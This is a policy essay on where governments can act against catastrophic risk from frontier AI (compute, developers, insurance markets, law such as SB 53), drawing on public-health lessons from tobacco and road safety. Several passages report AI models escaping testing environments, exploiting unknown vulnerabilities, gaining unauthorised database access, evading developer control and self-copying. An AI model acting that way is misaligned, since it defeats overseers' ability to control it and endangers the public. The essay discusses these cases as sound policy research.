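# Developer, compute, market or regulation: where to act on catastrophic risk from frontier AI

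## Where frontier AI risk can be acted on

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. A handful of companies train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Chatbots run on them, as do AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as code, browsers and networks. Many researchers and legislators fear that frontier models could contribute to a catastrophe, meaning mass deaths, vast economic loss or a lasting loss of human control. A long chain of firms links the chip factory to the people who would be harmed, and governments have to decide where along it to act. They can act through the companies that train the models, the supply of computing power, the market incentives those companies face, or the law.

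### Frontier AI and catastrophe, defined twice

Researchers usually define the frontier by capability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. It defines a frontier developer as one that designs and trains complete systems of this kind, which excludes firms that only build products on somebody else's model.

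A definition that moves with the technology is awkward in a statute, because a company needs to know beforehand whether the law applies to it. Legislators have therefore used thresholds based on compute, the processing that goes into a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) of September 2025 covers models whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. (A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step.) That total includes the compute a developer uses for later fine-tuning, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI legislation. The act also defines "large" frontier developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two figures, according to Legal 500's *New York RAISE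 Act* (2026). The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, and presumes that general-purpose models above it pose systemic risk, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes.

Compute is only a proxy for risk. The California legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk too, and the act requires a state department to review the definitions every year.

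Definitions of catastrophe differ much more. Buhl and colleagues have in mind tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage, or a serious disruption of the social and political order. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives the example of several million deaths. SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, but legislators lowered it before enactment.

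The statute is also narrower than the research definition in one respect. The incident must involve a frontier model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

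Buhl and colleagues would count a slow erosion of political order as a catastrophe, but SB 53 doesn't cover it because it involves no single incident. A developer could therefore comply fully with the law and still not address some of the risks that worry the researchers. Conversely, a developer that planned only for deaths in the tens of thousands would overlook events that the law covers.

### The chain from chips to consequences

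*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for the Institute for Law and AI, divides the path from silicon to harm into seven stages. It organizes the stages by role because one company can fill several roles. Google, for example, rents out computing power, supplies data through YouTube, trains models and runs the Gemini app.

The first place to act is chip design and manufacturing. *Mapping AI Policy* puts Nvidia's share of AI chip design at 80 to 95 per cent and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of advanced chip production at about 90 per cent. The Dutch firm ASML supplies all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the leading factories use. This concentration makes the industry a natural point of control. Chips are also easy to count and can be withheld, and the largest training runs need thousands of them in data centres that are sometimes visible by satellite.

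Cloud providers, chiefly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, rent this hardware to developers. They already meter each customer's usage for billing, and they can cut a customer off at once, whereas export controls take effect with a lag. Data suppliers are the third stage, but measures aimed at them mostly address privacy, copyright and bias.

The model developer turns chips and data into a trained model, tests it, and decides how to release it. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can continue to refuse requests and watch for abuse. Once it publishes the trained parameters, which makes the model "open-weight", anyone with enough hardware can run a copy, and the developer can't shut those copies down.

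Application deployers build products on the model. Many actors now work at this stage. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points to model adapters, who fine-tune a model for a particular field, and integrators, who fit it into an application. Next come the enabling platforms, such as online marketplaces, gig-work sites and social networks, through which a model's output has physical or social effects. Curl and Rozenshtein regard these platforms as the last major chokepoint, since a would-be weapon-maker still has to buy ingredients somewhere. The end user is last on their list. The public comes after the user, and most of its members had no part in these transactions and no chance to bargain over the risk.

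The actors along this chain differ in what they know and what they can control. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that deployers are often smaller and less technically able than developers, yet they adapt the model to the settings where harm occurs. Users know best what they mean to do with a system but may not know about failures that someone upstream has already found. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that providers of other software have sometimes shifted risk management onto end users who had little practical control over the risks.

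Choosing where to act involves a trade-off between reach and precision. A restriction on chips affects medical research as much as weapons work, because both use the same chips. A deployer can screen its customers and forbid particular uses, but only if it can see what they are doing. This precision is a good reason to act downstream for most harms from AI. It is a weaker reason where the harm is catastrophic, because a penalty on the user comes after the event and no court can compensate for tens of thousands of deaths.

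### Four levels, and the odd position of regulation

Measures against catastrophic risk take effect at four levels. The compute level covers the chip and cloud stages. On 16 November 2026, for instance, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop companies in China and other restricted countries from renting American computing power through data centres elsewhere. The developer level covers what happens inside the companies that train models. The standard example is a safety framework, a published policy naming the capabilities a developer considers dangerous and the safeguards it will apply if a model acquires them.

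The market level has no single stage and works through what customers will buy, what insurers charge and what injured parties can recover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes that the law require developers to carry deep insurance cover for specific catastrophic risks and bar them from meeting this requirement with a pure captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. At the regulatory level, a statute such as SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

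Regulation is hard to separate from the other levels because it often makes measures at those levels binding. SB 53 takes effect inside the developer, just as a voluntary framework does. The insurance proposal would also need a statute, and the chip rule is itself a regulation. It therefore helps to ask separately where a measure takes effect, who imposes it and who bears the duty.

| Measure | Where it takes effect | Who imposes it | Who bears the duty |
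|---|---|---|---|
| A voluntary safety framework | Developer | The developer | The developer |
| SB 53 | Developer | California's legislature | Frontier developers |
| The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips | Compute | US Commerce Department | Data centres abroad, chip exporters, foreign chip factories |
| Compulsory catastrophe insurance (a proposal) | Market | A legislature | Developers |

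The first two rows differ only in who imposes the duty, which matters a good deal because a company can rewrite its own policy but cannot repeal a statute. The chip rule divides the roles among more parties. The Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that data centres abroad must identify their end users if they serve companies in the restricted countries. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* (2026) reports that exporters and foreign chip factories must also look into who owns their customers. The rule places no duty on the companies that Washington wants to hold back.

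A single law can work at several levels. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a discussion draft in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, that would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment. It would also let a federal body limit the inputs to frontier development, which could include compute, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. As of early December 2026 it was still a draft, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after enactment.

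The executive and the courts can impose duties, as legislatures do. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, although federal policy has so far relied largely on voluntary safeguards (Tam, *United States*, 2026). *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation* as a test of whether existing law, which legislators wrote with human conduct in mind, can deal with breaches by a company's models and agents after they happen. The firm that bears a duty can also change. Under the EU's AI Act, a downstream firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the obligations of its provider.

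Some powers belong only to the state, such as compelling disclosure or ordering a shutdown. How much they achieve depends on whether officials can observe compliance, which is easier at some levels than at others. Officials can check fairly easily whether a shipment of chips crossed a border. To find out whether a company's internal practice matches its public promises, they need whistleblowers, audits or investigations, as Curl and Rozenshtein point out, and these cost more and reveal less.

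### Three routes to catastrophe

The literature that Chin surveys sorts the dangers into between two and six categories. Three routes to catastrophe matter most for choosing where to act: misuse, loss of control and competitive haste.

In misuse, a person sets out to do harm and a model makes it easier. The worst cases involve weapons of mass destruction or attacks on computer systems that a society depends on. Chin treats the model's capability as the hazard, but the same capability also has good uses. A model that can discuss virology in detail may help a vaccine researcher or a terrorist. Misuse offers many places to intervene. A cloud provider can check identities, a developer can train its model to refuse, and a marketplace can query a suspicious order. But a determined attacker needs only one unguarded route, and will try another provider or country if the first refuses. Controls on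 compute will also be inadequate if models that need only modest resources become dangerous.

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts in ways that its developer and users did not intend and cannot readily stop, even if nobody involved is malicious. Chin separates sudden from gradual loss of control; the gradual kind is harder to guard against because it may offer no obvious moment to raise the alarm. Until recently, much of this was conjecture. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer, Jon Bateman and colleagues and first published by the Carnegie Endowment, now counts such risks among "serious, documented concerns", because models have exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which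 models escaped their testing environments. An escape during testing can do damage before the model has any customers. Deployers and users then have no chance to prevent it, so responsibility falls on the developer and whoever supervises it.

Competitive haste causes harm indirectly. It makes the other two routes more likely, because a developer in a hurry tests less and releases sooner. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a race to the bottom in which companies cut corners on safety work that brings no market advantage. A company that slows down alone may lose ground to a less careful rival, so no single firm can fully solve the problem. Governments face similar pressure, and some may decline to regulate their own chip industries for fear of losing an advantage to another country. SB 53's list of incidents does not include haste, but newer proposals do address it. Recommendations that California's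 governor, Gavin Newsom, released on 18 November 2026 include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

### Who knows best, and who is free to act

People who accept all three routes still disagree about how far to rely on developers. On one side, Buhl and colleagues argue that developers know more about their systems than regulators do, and know it earlier, and that some of their expertise is hard to pass on even when the law requires them to share it. Detailed rules written by outsiders may therefore be wrong from the start or soon out of date, so Buhl and colleagues would rather have the developer make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use. In their illustrative sketch, the developer has to show that the yearly probability of the system causing an event with 1,000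 or more deaths is below one in ten million. The developer chooses the methods and somebody else reviews the argument. SB 53, as *Trust but Verify* describes it, takes a similar approach. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check the claims.

The other side accepts that developers have the expertise but doubts that they are free to use it. A developer may know which test to run and still skip it because a competitor is about to release. On this view, pressure from rivals, investors and customers determines how much a company spends on safety, and better knowledge inside the company does not reduce that pressure. Under the California recommendations, which reflect this view, the state rather than the companies would set baseline standards, and developers would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

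Much of the first argument still holds after the second. Tort lawyers argue that liability should fall on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply, the "least-cost avoider", and for a dangerous flaw in a model that will often be the developer. This is a reason to place the duty on developers, but not to let them decide how strict it should be. Their superior knowledge is a poor qualification for that decision because they also pay for the precautions. The harder problem for the second side is whether a state that sets the standard can tell if a developer has met it. Buhl and colleagues warn that inadequate safety cases may pass review, and that regulators who rely on industry for information may never build their own expertise. California's answer is SB 813, a new law that sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models for safety. Newsom has ordered state agencies to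 speed up its implementation.

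## How public health chose among levels for tobacco and road deaths

Cigarette makers and car makers also knew more about their products than their regulators did, and paid for the precautions. Since the 1950s, public health researchers have argued over whether to reduce deaths from smoking and car crashes by acting on the smoker or driver, the product, its price or the law. They have developed several frameworks for sorting these options, and now have decades of measurements to compare with them.

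### Levels, from the individual to public policy

American health programmes of the 1970s and 1980s put much of their effort into persuading people to live differently. Critics accused the supporters of these programmes of blaming the victim and neglecting social causes, as *An Ecological Perspective on Health Promotion Programs* reported in 1988. In that article McLeroy, Bibeau and colleagues (1988) proposed what is now usually called the social-ecological model. It places the causes of unhealthy behaviour at five levels, which Rimer and Glanz (2005), in *Theory at a Glance*, a guide for the US National Cancer Institute, define:

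- intrapersonal: a person's knowledge, attitudes, beliefs and personality;
- interpersonal: family, friends and peers;
- institutional: the rules and informal structures of organisations;
- community: social networks and norms;
- public policy: local, state and federal law.

A single missed mammogram can have causes at several of these levels. The woman may fear the result, her doctor may forget to mention the test, the clinic may have only a part-time radiologist, and she may have no insurance. A leaflet about breast cancer helps with her fear but not with the other three causes.

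McLeroy and colleagues assumed that a better social environment changes individuals, but also that changing the environment requires individuals' support. Golden (2015) argues that health workers have studied how policies change people but paid much less attention to how people get policies adopted. Golden's version of the model is therefore "inside out", with policy at the centre and the distribution of power and resources among individuals in the outermost ring. Neither version ranks the levels by how much good a measure at each would do.

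### Phases of an injury, stages of prevention

William Haddon, a physician who had led the US road safety agency, argued that energy injures people much as a germ infects them. The CDC, the US public health agency, explains that the agent in a car crash is kinetic energy, which reaches the body in amounts beyond human tolerance. That tolerance is higher than most people suppose. Baker and Haddon (1974), in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, cite a researcher named Stapp who, properly strapped in, slowed from 632 miles per hour to a standstill in 1.4 seconds without permanent injury. Deaths can therefore be prevented by protecting people during crashes as well as by preventing crashes.

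Haddon divided an injury into the phases before, during and after the event. His matrix crosses these phases with the person, the vehicle (or whatever else carries the energy) and the environment, so that each cell holds possible measures. He also drew up ten strategies, which *Tools to Assess and Reduce Injury Risk (Part 1)* lists in order. Most of the examples here come from Baker and Haddon:

1. Eliminate the hazard (do not make gunpowder).
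2. Reduce its amount (build cars with a lower top speed).
3. Prevent its release (put a safety catch on a gun).
4. Modify the rate or spread of its release (make cloth that burns slowly).
5. Separate people from it in space or time (build pavements and phase traffic lights).
6. Put a barrier in between (install guardrails).
7. Change its basic qualities (use signposts that yield when a car hits them).
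8. Strengthen the person (treat osteoporosis, which makes bones break easily).
9. Counter the damage (send an ambulance).
10. Stabilise, heal and rehabilitate the injured.

Most of these measures are what Haddon called passive, meaning they need no effort from the person at risk. Purifying the public water supply is a passive alternative to telling households to boil their water, which is an active measure. Runyan and Baker (2009), in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, expect passive measures to protect more people because they don't depend on knowledge, willpower or consistently correct behaviour.

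Doctors also divide prevention into primary, secondary and tertiary stages. Primary prevention stops a disease from arising. *Health Promotion* describes secondary prevention as early detection and treatment, and tertiary prevention as patient care and support. For lung cancer, primary prevention means fewer smokers, and secondary prevention means finding tumours early. Early detection can save lives. In the US National Lung Screening Trial, which randomised about 53,000 current and former heavy smokers, 20 per cent fewer people died of lung cancer after CT scans than after chest X-rays. Which stage a measure belongs to depends on what counts as a disease. According to *The concept of prevention*, doctors now sometimes count high blood pressure as a disease in its own right, and a pill for it then counts as treatment rather than primary prevention.

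### High-risk people and whole populations

In 1985 the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that the reason a particular person falls ill can differ from the reason a population has so much illness. If everybody smoked 20 cigarettes a day, he wrote, comparing patients with healthy people would suggest that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Marmot's *Economic and social determinants of disease* gives a real example from a cohort of British civil servants. Smokers made up 95 per cent of those who died of lung cancer, yet age, smoking and employment level together explained only 7 per cent of the variation between individuals, because most smokers die of something else.

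Rose matched each question with a strategy. A high-risk strategy finds and protects the most susceptible people, while a population strategy lowers the risk a little for everyone. He used figures on Down's syndrome to show why a population strategy can matter more. Mothers aged 45 or over had a risk of 34.6 per 1,000 births, about 50 times the 0.7 per 1,000 among mothers under 30. But the younger group had 78 per cent of all births and therefore 51 per cent of the affected babies. Mothers aged 40 and over had 13 per cent of the affected babies, so even a perfect programme for them would have missed the other 87 per cent.

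A measure can do a great deal for a population and very little for each person who takes part. Rose called this drawback of the population strategy the prevention paradox. Travelwest's *The prevention paradox and population strategies applied to transport* gives the example of seat belts, which many hundreds of people must wear to prevent one death, so each of them has little reason to bother. A small risk of side effects can also cancel the benefit. In a World Health Organization (WHO) trial, the cholesterol drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, although only about one patient in 1,000 had fatal complications each year. Rose concluded that removing an unnatural exposure, such as cigarette smoke, is presumably safe, but that anyone who adds a new protective device or drug must first prove it is safe.

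### Tobacco, from the doctor's surgery to the treaty

Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published their comparison of 709 lung cancer patients with 709 other patients in 1950, and the US Surgeon General declared smoking a cause of lung cancer in 1964. The obvious first response was to advise smokers to quit, which Russell and colleagues tested in 1979 on 2,138 smokers at five London general practices. Among those whose doctor told them to stop, gave them a leaflet and warned of a follow-up, 5.1 per cent quit and were still not smoking a year later, against 0.3 per cent of those who got no advice. Advice takes a minute or two, and a 5 per cent success rate across a whole country's practices adds up to a large number of people, though many doctors found such rates disheartening. Drugs help too. A 2018 Cochrane review of 133 trials found that nicotine replacement raised the chance of quitting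 by roughly 55 per cent, though most users still failed.

Changes to the product did much worse. Filter cigarettes grew from under 1 per cent of US sales in 1950 to about half in 1960, and low-tar "light" brands followed. Smoking machines measured less tar, but people took deeper and more frequent puffs to get their usual nicotine, and their fingers and lips covered the ventilation holes that diluted the smoke in the machine. The National Cancer Institute concluded in 2001 that 50 years of design changes had brought no convincing public health benefit. The Surgeon General's 2014 report found that the changes had raised smokers' risk of one type of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma. Rose had warned about this kind of measure, a new protective device that leaves the cause in place and reaches the market before anybody has shown that it is safe. The changes may also have kept some worried smokers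 from quitting.

Taxes have the best evidence of any measure for reducing smoking across a population. In their 2011 summary of an international expert review, Chaloupka, Straif and Leon reported that a 10 per cent price rise in rich countries cuts consumption by about 4 per cent. Roughly half of that reduction comes from people quitting or not starting, and the rest from smokers cutting down. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing places and years with different prices, because they can't randomise a national tax. Governments often tighten other rules when they raise taxes, so a single study can easily overestimate the tax's effect. The finding is persuasive because studies from many countries and periods agree.

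Saffer and Chaloupka (2000), using data from 22 rich countries between 1970 and 1992, found that comprehensive bans on tobacco advertising reduced smoking, while partial bans had little or no effect. The likely reason is that a company barred from television can buy billboards and sponsor sport instead. Limits on sales can work even in one town. Needham, Massachusetts, raised its minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 in 2005. Kessel Schneider and colleagues reported that smoking among its high-school pupils fell from 13 to 7 per cent between 2006 and 2010, compared with a fall from 15 to 12 per cent in 16 nearby communities. Needham was a single town that had chosen to act, so other local differences may explain part of the gap.

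Litigation worked partly as a tax. In the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement, the largest US cigarette manufacturers promised 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and agreed to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in their marketing. They raised prices by 45 cents a packet that same month, so smokers paid much of the bill and some quit. Unlike a tax, the lawsuits also forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal documents.

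The WHO's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, in force since 2005, commits more than 180 parties to act on price, advertising, packaging, smoke-free places and help for quitters. Gravely and colleagues (2017) compared 126 countries and found that each additional measure a country fully adopted was associated with a further fall of 1.57 percentage points in smoking prevalence over ten years. But Hoffman and colleagues (2019) compared consumption in 71 countries before and after the treaty and found no sign that it had sped up the decline. Both could be right, because many governments ratified the convention without fully carrying out its measures.

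### Firms that shape the exposure and the rules

Unlike energy, which is the hazard in Haddon's scheme, a cigarette company has interests and responds when a government acts. Gilmore, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and conceptualising the commercial determinants of health*, built a model around this difference. They define commercial determinants as "the systems, practices and pathways through which commercial actors drive health and equity", which allows for good effects as well as bad ones.

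Gilmore and colleagues describe a cycle in which selling harmful products strengthens firms' influence over regulation. Firms sell a product whose costs fall partly on people who never agreed to bear them, which economists call an externality. The price is therefore too low, so people use too much of the product and profits rise. The firms then have more money to influence the rules, while the governments and citizens who pay for the damage have less money to resist. Gilmore and colleagues distinguish three kinds of corporate power, all of which appear in the history of tobacco. Instrumental power is direct influence on decisions, such as lobbying. Structural power comes from conditions that limit others' choices. Philip Morris used it in 2011, when it challenged Australia's plain packaging law under an investment treaty. It lost in 2015, but by then other governments had seen how much such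 a law might cost to defend. Discursive power shapes opinions and norms, an aim a tobacco executive stated openly in a 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product."

The industry also adapted to rules it had failed to stop. When US law banned the word "light" from packets in 2010, Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold, and smokers could still recognise them by colour.

It is less certain how much illness this account explains. The abstract of *Defining and conceptualising the commercial determinants of health* attributes at least a third of global deaths to tobacco, ultra-processed food, fossil fuels and alcohol, but the body of the accepted manuscript gives the figure as a third of preventable deaths, which is a smaller number. Both figures count deaths linked to the products, including deaths among people who would smoke or drink even if no company advertised or lobbied. The account of how firms respond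 to regulation does not depend on the total.

### Road deaths through Haddon's matrix

In Haddon's own field, there is a choice of measures in every phase. The matrix below includes examples from *A life course approach to injury prevention* and from Baker and Haddon, along with a few standard ones.

| Phase | Person | Vehicle | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | Sobriety, skill, speed | Brakes, lights, visibility | Speed limits, graduated licences, separate routes for pedestrians |
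| During the crash | Wearing a seat belt | Belts, airbags, cushioned steering column | Guardrails, yielding signposts |
| After the crash | General health | Easy access for rescuers | Ambulances, trauma centres |

Baker and Haddon considered alcohol the most important human factor before a serious crash. Between half and three-quarters of the drivers who had apparently caused the crash that killed them had been drinking. But Baker and Haddon warned against choosing measures by how important each cause was. A guardrail protects a drunk driver, a novice and a driver whose brakes have failed, so it may save more lives than a campaign against any one of these causes. Pedestrian deaths also depend on the environment. In Baltimore most victims were very young, elderly or drunk, while in Rio de Janeiro most were sober adults of working age. They died at about 20 times the rate for the same group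 in Baltimore, partly because Rio's streets were so dangerous.

Seat belts provide the clearest comparison of levels, because Americans tried many ways to get people to wear them. They began with a television campaign. Researchers showed the advertisements repeatedly on only one of a town's two cable networks, and belt use did not rise. Buzzers and warning lights in 1972 cars had no substantial effect either, because most people found ways around them. The 1974 models would not start until the people in front had fastened their belts. About half of drivers in those cars wore belts, compared with a quarter in cars without the lock. Motorists hated the device so much that Congress banned the requirement that same year, which illustrates McLeroy and colleagues' point about public support.

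Laws that required people to wear belts lasted better. New York passed the first in the United States in 1984, 16 years after federal rules began requiring belts in every new car. Only about one American driver in seven wore a belt at the time. A 2001 review by Dinh-Zarr and colleagues found that such laws raised belt use by a median of 33 percentage points and cut fatal injuries by a median of 9 per cent. Deaths fell less than the rise in use would suggest, probably because the most reckless drivers are the last to comply. Where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, deaths fell by a further 8 per cent.

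Vehicle standards saved an estimated 328,551 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2002, according to Travelwest's *Kinetic Energy Management, Haddon's Matrix, and Road Safety*, which credits Haddon's approach. The figure comes from a statistical model by the US road safety agency that also counted lives saved by technologies manufacturers had adopted voluntarily. Seat belts account for about half of the total, but they only protect people who wear them, so the standard requiring belts in cars and the law requiring people to wear them depended on each other.

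Baker and Haddon had high hopes for airbags because they need no effort from anyone. Airbags save lives, but between 1990 and 2008 their inflation killed about 290 people in the United States, many of them children, mostly in cars built before engineers reduced the force. Treatment after a crash also affects survival. MacKenzie and colleagues (2006) compared 18 hospitals with trauma centres to 51 without and found that seriously injured patients were 25 per cent less likely to die within a year if they went to a trauma centre.

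### Do upstream measures work better?

Public health teaching generally favours "upstream" measures, which change policies and surroundings, over "downstream" ones, which treat or persuade individuals. Golden accepts that upstream measures can reach more people with less effort from each person, but objects that health workers assume these measures are more effective, more efficient and fairer. Legislators may weaken them, and some have unintended effects on health.

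The usual lesson, that upstream measures work better, holds up well for tobacco prices and belt laws but needs qualifying elsewhere. Low-tar cigarettes and seat-belt buzzers both changed the product for millions of people but achieved little, because smokers could compensate for the lower tar and drivers could get around the buzzers. Other measures worked but then lost political support. *Identifying and Choosing Prevention Strategies* recounts that when the federal government stopped withholding highway money from states without motorcycle helmet laws, most states repealed or weakened theirs, and riders' death rates rose again. How far upstream a measure sits is therefore a poor guide by itself. It helps more to ask whether the measure depends on repeated effort by the people at risk, whether companies or customers can get around it, and whether voters will tolerate it.

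Treating individuals also saved lives, through advice, nicotine replacement, lung screening and trauma care. Randomised trials support all of these except trauma care, whereas most evidence for taxes and laws is observational. The evidence that nicotine patches work is therefore arguably stronger than the evidence that advertising bans do, although the bans may well have prevented more deaths. The two approaches can also be combined. Rimer and Glanz say, without giving figures, that workplace clinics for smokers have more effect where the employer and the city also restrict smoking. Doyle, Furey and Flowers (2006), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, revisited Rose's argument after 20 years and concluded that health services need both of his strategies.

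Good evidence on smoking took decades to gather. Doll and Hill began following British doctors in 1951, and Doll and his later colleagues reported the 50-year results in 2004. Lifelong smokers died about ten years earlier than non-smokers, and smokers who quit at 30 avoided almost all of that loss. The United States had required a health warning on every cigarette packet since 1966, on much thinner evidence.

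## Public health frameworks applied to AI

Health researchers and AI policy researchers have begun applying these frameworks to AI, mostly since 2024. Much of their work concerns everyday harms, such as biased medical software and teenagers' dependence on chatbots. The few papers on catastrophe borrow more from emergency planning, climate policy and the anti-nuclear movement than from epidemiology.

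### Transfers aimed at everyday harm

In *AI Governance*, Wagner, Doerr and Schmit (2024) call AI a structural determinant of health, meaning that it shapes the social and economic conditions that make people well or ill. For example, an algorithm that decides who gets a bank loan can widen gaps in wealth and home ownership. They want lawmakers to adopt the principle of harm reduction, under which a workable partial solution is better than an ideal one that practical obstacles block. Health workers apply this principle when they give clean needles to people who inject drugs. Many people regard a thorough AI statute as the ideal, but technology changes faster than legislatures can act. Wagner and colleagues therefore favour starting with "soft law", the often voluntary standards that an industry can revise quickly, and tying it to statutes for enforcement. American regulators do something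 similar when they rely on hospital accreditation standards from the Joint Commission, a private body.

This argument applies better to everyday harm than to catastrophe. If most lenders follow a voluntary standard on bias, most borrowers benefit, but a single developer that ignores a standard on weapons may cause a catastrophe. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that eight of the 20 companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks failed to do so.

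Wagner and colleagues also use research on social determinants to weigh harms that are hard to compare. For example, a hospital might have to weigh a staffing tool's racial bias against its efficiency, and epidemiologists can tell it how much discrimination damages health. The paper also draws on One Health, an approach that treats the health of people, animals and the environment as connected, to warn that writing AI rules separately for each sector could obstruct work on antibiotic resistance. That work needs doctors, vets and farmers to cooperate. The paper mentions AI as a threat to human existence only in passing.

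Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, compare AI to air pollution. Pollution researchers distinguish ambient exposure, the level of a pollutant in the shared air, from personal exposure, the amount one individual takes in. Parikh and colleagues count asking a chatbot for health advice as personal exposure. Ambient exposure comes from the algorithms that rank search results or decide insurance claims, and it reaches people who have never used a chatbot. Education can change personal exposure, but changing ambient exposure requires regulation. They also describe where the comparison fails. AI can improve health as well as damage it, moderate use might help where heavy use harms, and a chatbot may change between measurements because its developer has updated it.

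Epidemiologists have often acted before they understood the mechanism behind a disease. John Snow traced cholera to contaminated water without knowing which bacterium caused it, and Doll and Hill linked smoking to lung cancer decades before biologists worked out the molecular details. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) treats these cases as a precedent for AI, whose inner workings researchers still struggle to explain. It proposes software that would record what happens whenever a professional such as a doctor or loan officer consults an AI system. A second AI model would then score how well the advice fits the relevant policy and evidence. With enough records, an institution might learn which kinds of advice tend to go wrong, even if it doesn't know why.

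So far Tempest-Walters has tried the scoring on 57 treatment plans for 19 fictional rheumatology patients. When the judging model scored every plan twice, it gave the same policy score 84 per cent of the time and the same evidence score 81 per cent of the time. But it also rated a board of specialists slightly below GPT-4 on evidence, partly because the specialists relied on knowledge outside the guideline it was marking against. Consistent scores can therefore be wrong, and Tempest-Walters has yet to test whether they predict harm to patients. Tempest-Walters describes the method as analogous to epidemiology and not a form of it, since the measuring instrument is the same kind of system as the thing it measures. (Medicine has inspired other analogies too. Jeong (2026), in *Model Medicine*, treats the AI model itself as the patient.)

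Injury researchers have adapted Haddon's matrix to self-driving cars by combining it with the Swiss cheese model. In that model, each safeguard is a slice of cheese with holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Haddon gave the driver, the vehicle and the surroundings separate roles, but in a self-driving car all of them take part in the driving. The combined version therefore has six layers: people, software, hardware, communications networks, roads and the social setting. Designers can then look for a safeguard in one layer that makes up for a hole in another, though the harm they are trying to prevent is still the ordinary road crash.

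### Transfers aimed at catastrophe

Armitage (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health*, writes about a hypothetical AI system that matches or exceeds human ability across many fields. Attackers might use it to create new pathogens or cripple hospitals. It might also pursue a good aim in a terrible way, for instance by quarantining everybody to control an infectious disease. Armitage borrows a form of organisation from public health. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War won the 1985 Nobel Peace Prize for educating people about the medical consequences of nuclear war, and he wants health workers to build a similar coalition on AI. His proposal would partly address Golden's complaint that health workers neglect how policies get adopted, but it gives a government no guidance on which policy to adopt.

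Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offer more help with that choice. They describe a causal chain in which somebody develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Most measures against advanced AI act on development and spread. Bernardi and colleagues expect these to become less effective as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. They therefore want society to adapt to capabilities that have already spread, much as countries adapt to climate change as well as cutting emissions. Their scheme has three kinds of measure, which they illustrate with a terrorist attack on computers that run essential services:

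- Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or more costly. Countries can agree to track and prosecute cyberterrorists across borders.
- Defence stops the use from causing the initial harm. Operators can use AI to find and patch weaknesses in their own systems.
- Remedy limits the damage once the initial harm has occurred. Hospitals can install backup power.

The scheme covers harms ranging in scale from election manipulation to loss of control, but remedy looks weak for the largest of them. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that if AI systems end up making high-stakes decisions badly and without effective oversight, government agencies could remove them from those roles, as antitrust agencies intervene against companies. That assumes people would still have the power to do so. Bernardi and colleagues offer such measures only as aids to brainstorming and make no claim about their merits.

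Chinese emergency law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases, which a national standards committee applied to generative AI in guidelines of September 2025. Zhang and colleagues build on this by proposing measures against catastrophe for each phase. During prevention and preparedness, companies would set capability thresholds and decide in advance which safeguards each one triggers. Monitoring and early warning would include regular tests for dangerous capabilities and a constant watch for suspicious queries. During response and rescue, a developer could suspend access to a dangerous model, and a cloud provider could cut off the hardware that a runaway system needs to copy itself. During recovery and reconstruction, investigators would look for failures without assigning blame, and staff would rehearse past incidents. Zhang and colleagues focus mainly on the first two phases,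 which they compare to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes. They concede that China's existing rules mostly address objectionable content and ordinary security problems.

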